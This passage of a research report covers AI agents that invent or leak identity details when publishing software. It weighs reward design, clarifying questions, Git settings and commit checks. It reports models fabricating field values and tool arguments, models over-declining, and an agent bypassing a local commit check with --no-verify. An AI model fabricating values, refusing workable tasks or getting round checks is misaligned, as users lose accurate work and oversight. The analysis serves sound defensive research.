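Research on factual questions supports the arithmetic above. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that when a reward separates only right answers from wrong ones, models almost stop admitting that they don't know. They kept admitting it when an admission scored 0 and a made-up answer scored −1. However, *KARL* (2026) found that fixed scores like these can leave a model stuck declining too many questions. Most attempts early in training are wrong, so declining scores better than trying, and the model may decline so often that it stops improving.

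The size of the reward for declining therefore matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward can reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varies the reward by question. If the model has an estimated chance *p* of answering correctly, declining earns about 1 − *p*, with further adjustments if the model declines too often or too rarely. An agent has almost no chance of guessing which handle Joan wants, so it would earn nearly the full reward for declining to guess.

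### Needless questions

An agent that asks more doesn't necessarily ask about the right things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, recorded 609 questions from all the models it tested. Only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something already stated and 23% had nothing to do with the user's requirements. Users left out the most in tasks about finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of those cases.

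Telling a model to ask more is not enough either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid about 40% of the sentences in a simulated customer's replies. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a hidden sentence, but the success rate rose only 1.9 percentage points for an untrained model and fell 1.2 points for a trained one. The agents were poor at recognising gaps, and marked as missing about half of the details they had received.

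Questions may also make users less watchful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study with 180 participants, people who first answered clarifying questions agreed with a faulty passage 66% of the time, compared with 57% for those who didn't. They also reported the fault less often (30% of cases, compared with 38%). If Joan's agent asks her about the version number and the release notes, she may be more likely to trust the maintainer's name without checking it.

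Developers can build the quality of questions into the reward. *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to four things: whether the request already answers the question, whether the question is specific to the task, whether the user could answer it, and how much the missing information matters. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure the benefit directly. They copy a conversation at one point, let the agent ask in one copy and proceed as it likes in the other, and compare the results:

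value of a question = average score after asking − average score after proceeding.

In their example, an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline. Asking about an arrival deadline can help it choose, whereas asking which airline the user prefers only reveals something about the user. With a small model, the method scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method at judging whether a request lacked information, and 13.2 points higher on a travel task.

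The value of asking depends on what the score includes. If the score records only whether quietphone's release went out, asking Joan for a maintainer's name adds nothing, because "Peter Hallam" would have worked as well. Asking has value only if the score also counts links to railtimes, or at least whether Joan approved the name.

### Leaving an optional field empty

A model can learn to ask about missing required values without learning to leave optional fields blank. If the package site accepts a blank maintainer, the blank and "Peter Hallam" both earn 1 point in the example above, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer either. A small penalty for inventing values would make the blank score higher. A model that has learned to ask about every gap would instead interrupt Joan over fields that nobody needs.

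The training data described here does little to teach models to leave a field blank. Ross et al. and Greenstein et al. both remove only required values. The IBM prompt for generating tool calls specifies several arguments per call and realistic values instead of placeholders, which may even encourage a model to fill more fields.

Some models fill in optional fields even when they can't know the right value. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave models a real web service with twenty fields, of which the task needed three. Some of the other fields had values that were impossible to guess, such as a cursor that marks the next page of results. Two models filled in a field of this kind in every call (58 out of 58 and 67 out of 67), while five others never did. This suggests that models can leave such fields blank, though the experiment can't show whether training produced that behavior.

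A model can fill a required text field by writing that the information is missing. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets with no transcript, it invented the customer's mood, which it had to choose from a fixed list, in all 20 trials. It never invented the customer's words, because it could write "no quote available" in a text field. A maintainer field also takes text, so the model might write "unknown" there, though it may be more likely to invent a name than a quotation. Telling models not to fabricate generally failed when the format required an answer. Claude Opus was one of two exceptions, and sometimes replied in its own format that it had insufficient data. A program could recognise such a response and pass the question to Joan.

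### Making invented names less repetitive

Developers could instead accept that agents will invent names and try to make those names more varied. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested several ways to do this in fiction. In their best method, the model writes a story with gaps for the names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program checks how common each name was in the model's earlier stories and in the current batch. It picks the most probable set in which every name has a share below 2%, then adds those names to its count.

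The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, but the method used 3.3 times as many tokens. Asking for several sets of names without the count still cut repetition by 89%. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced repetition but created new favourites, such as Hemlock. It also lowered the share of English names found in a US register of real names from 52% to 20%, while the best method lowered it only to 44%.

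For agents, more variety would make false links between strangers rarer but could make true links stronger. Lowering the chance of a match from 7.3% to 0.4% is like going from about 14 equally common names to 250, so two strangers whose agents use the model would share a name about one-eighteenth as often. But if Joan's agent saves a name and uses it for both projects, the match becomes 18 times stronger as evidence (about 8.0 bits instead of 3.8), so more variety is safe only if the agent also stops reusing names.

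The count of earlier names is also harder to keep outside a single batch of stories. Agents that work for different people don't share a count, and a company that kept a central one would hold a list of its users' pseudonyms. For usernames, a random generator gives far more variety with almost no extra work, so the method is useful mainly where a name has to look like a person's.

### Whether a rule about names would carry over

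An agent trained on thousands of maintainer fields might still invent authors in Git settings. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study of older Claude models. Training on cases like those in a test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. But training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a rather different task, cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

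This suggests teaching an agent why a name on a public page can expose someone, using examples from many settings, rather than giving it one rule about maintainers. An agent that understood the reason might also hesitate to put Joan's address in a web request. But the study was about ethical misbehaviour, and a model may not treat filling in a name as an ethical matter.

Training can also fail to carry over in tool use. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a model that had learned to decline workplace requests that asked for no action. When a request matched a tool's topic but needed something else, the model called the tool anyway and made up arguments. Asked about a lion's dominant genetic trait, it entered "Lion" as the identifier of a genetic variant. Training had left it less restrained in such cases than the base model.

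*Clarify Before Executing* (2026) reports that preference training raised an agent's success on 3D design tasks with missing information from 52.0% to 59.4%, but the agent became worse at contradicting users who had made a mistake. A developer who trains an agent to ask for names would need to check whether the training also changed its other behavior.

### Safeguards outside the model

Unlike training, software can enforce a rule every time, but only in the places its developers thought of. Making a field optional, or letting it hold null, removes the pressure to invent a value but doesn't stop a model from inventing one anyway. Hiding unneeded fields from the model is more reliable. When *SilentProbe* reduced the twenty fields to the three that mattered, the models filled exactly three. The program behind the tool still needs a safe default for each hidden field.

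Git has a setting, `user.useConfigOnly`, that stops it from guessing a missing name or email address. It is off by default. The documentation suggests turning it on for the whole computer and saving a name there but no address, so that Git asks for an address in each newly copied project. Joan should leave out the name as well, since it would appear in both projects. She could run these commands inside quietphone's folder, then set a separate identity for railtimes in the same way:

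```text
git config --global user.useConfigOnly true
git config --global --unset user.name
git config --global --unset user.email
git config user.name "fencepost"
git config user.email "fencepost@example.com"
```

If a new project has no identity set, trying to commit will now produce an error instead of a commit under her legal name. But an agent that gets the error can make up an identity and save it. Environment variables also override these settings, and the settings don't affect the maintainer field in a package's metadata.

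A commit check can catch some of the remaining errors. Before each commit, Git can run a script that compares the author with a list of identities allowed in that project. The script would reject both "Peter Hallam" and Joan's work address, so it works whether the agent invented or borrowed the value. An agent can skip a check on Joan's computer by adding `--no-verify` to the command. It can't skip one on the server that receives the commits, but many users don't control that server.

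Separate memory for each project prevents a handle in quietphone's notes from reaching railtimes. It doesn't cover computer-wide settings, files that Joan copies, or an account address that the product puts into every session.

### A test with paired projects

None of these measures has a published test against the harm itself, which is a link that the user didn't want. Such a test could give each simulated user two projects, one under a legal name and one under a pseudonym, with a fixed sheet stating which details belong to which. An agent would do ordinary jobs in both, such as publishing a release. The researchers would vary whether the identity fields are optional or required and whether the agent keeps a memory between projects, which gives four conditions. They would count:

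- how many fields the agent filled with supplied, borrowed or invented values or with placeholders, and how many it left blank
- how often a value from one project turned up in the other
- how often the agent told the user what it had written and where
- how many questions it asked, and how many were needless
- how many jobs it finished, so that an agent that refuses everything doesn't come out best.

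*LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, has usable definitions of unnecessary and redundant questions. An unnecessary question asks about something the task already states, and a redundant one repeats an earlier question.

A separate matching program would then receive only the public records and try to identify which projects share an owner. With 300 simulated users, there would be 300 true pairs and 89,700 ways to pair one user's pseudonymous project with another user's named one, so even fairly rare false links would appear. Some pseudonymous projects should have no partner, as is often the case in reality. Running the program once with the identity fields visible and once with them hidden would show how many true and false links the fields caused, separately from subject, style and timing. A second matcher that treats every name as rare would show how many false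 links default names cause for an observer who doesn't know they are defaults.

In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. An invented answer would look like a supplied value, so the researchers should check every answer against the fixed sheet. They should also avoid mentioning privacy in the main condition, because agents identified far fewer people when Ko and colleagues told them to protect privacy, and most users would never think to give that instruction before publishing a package.
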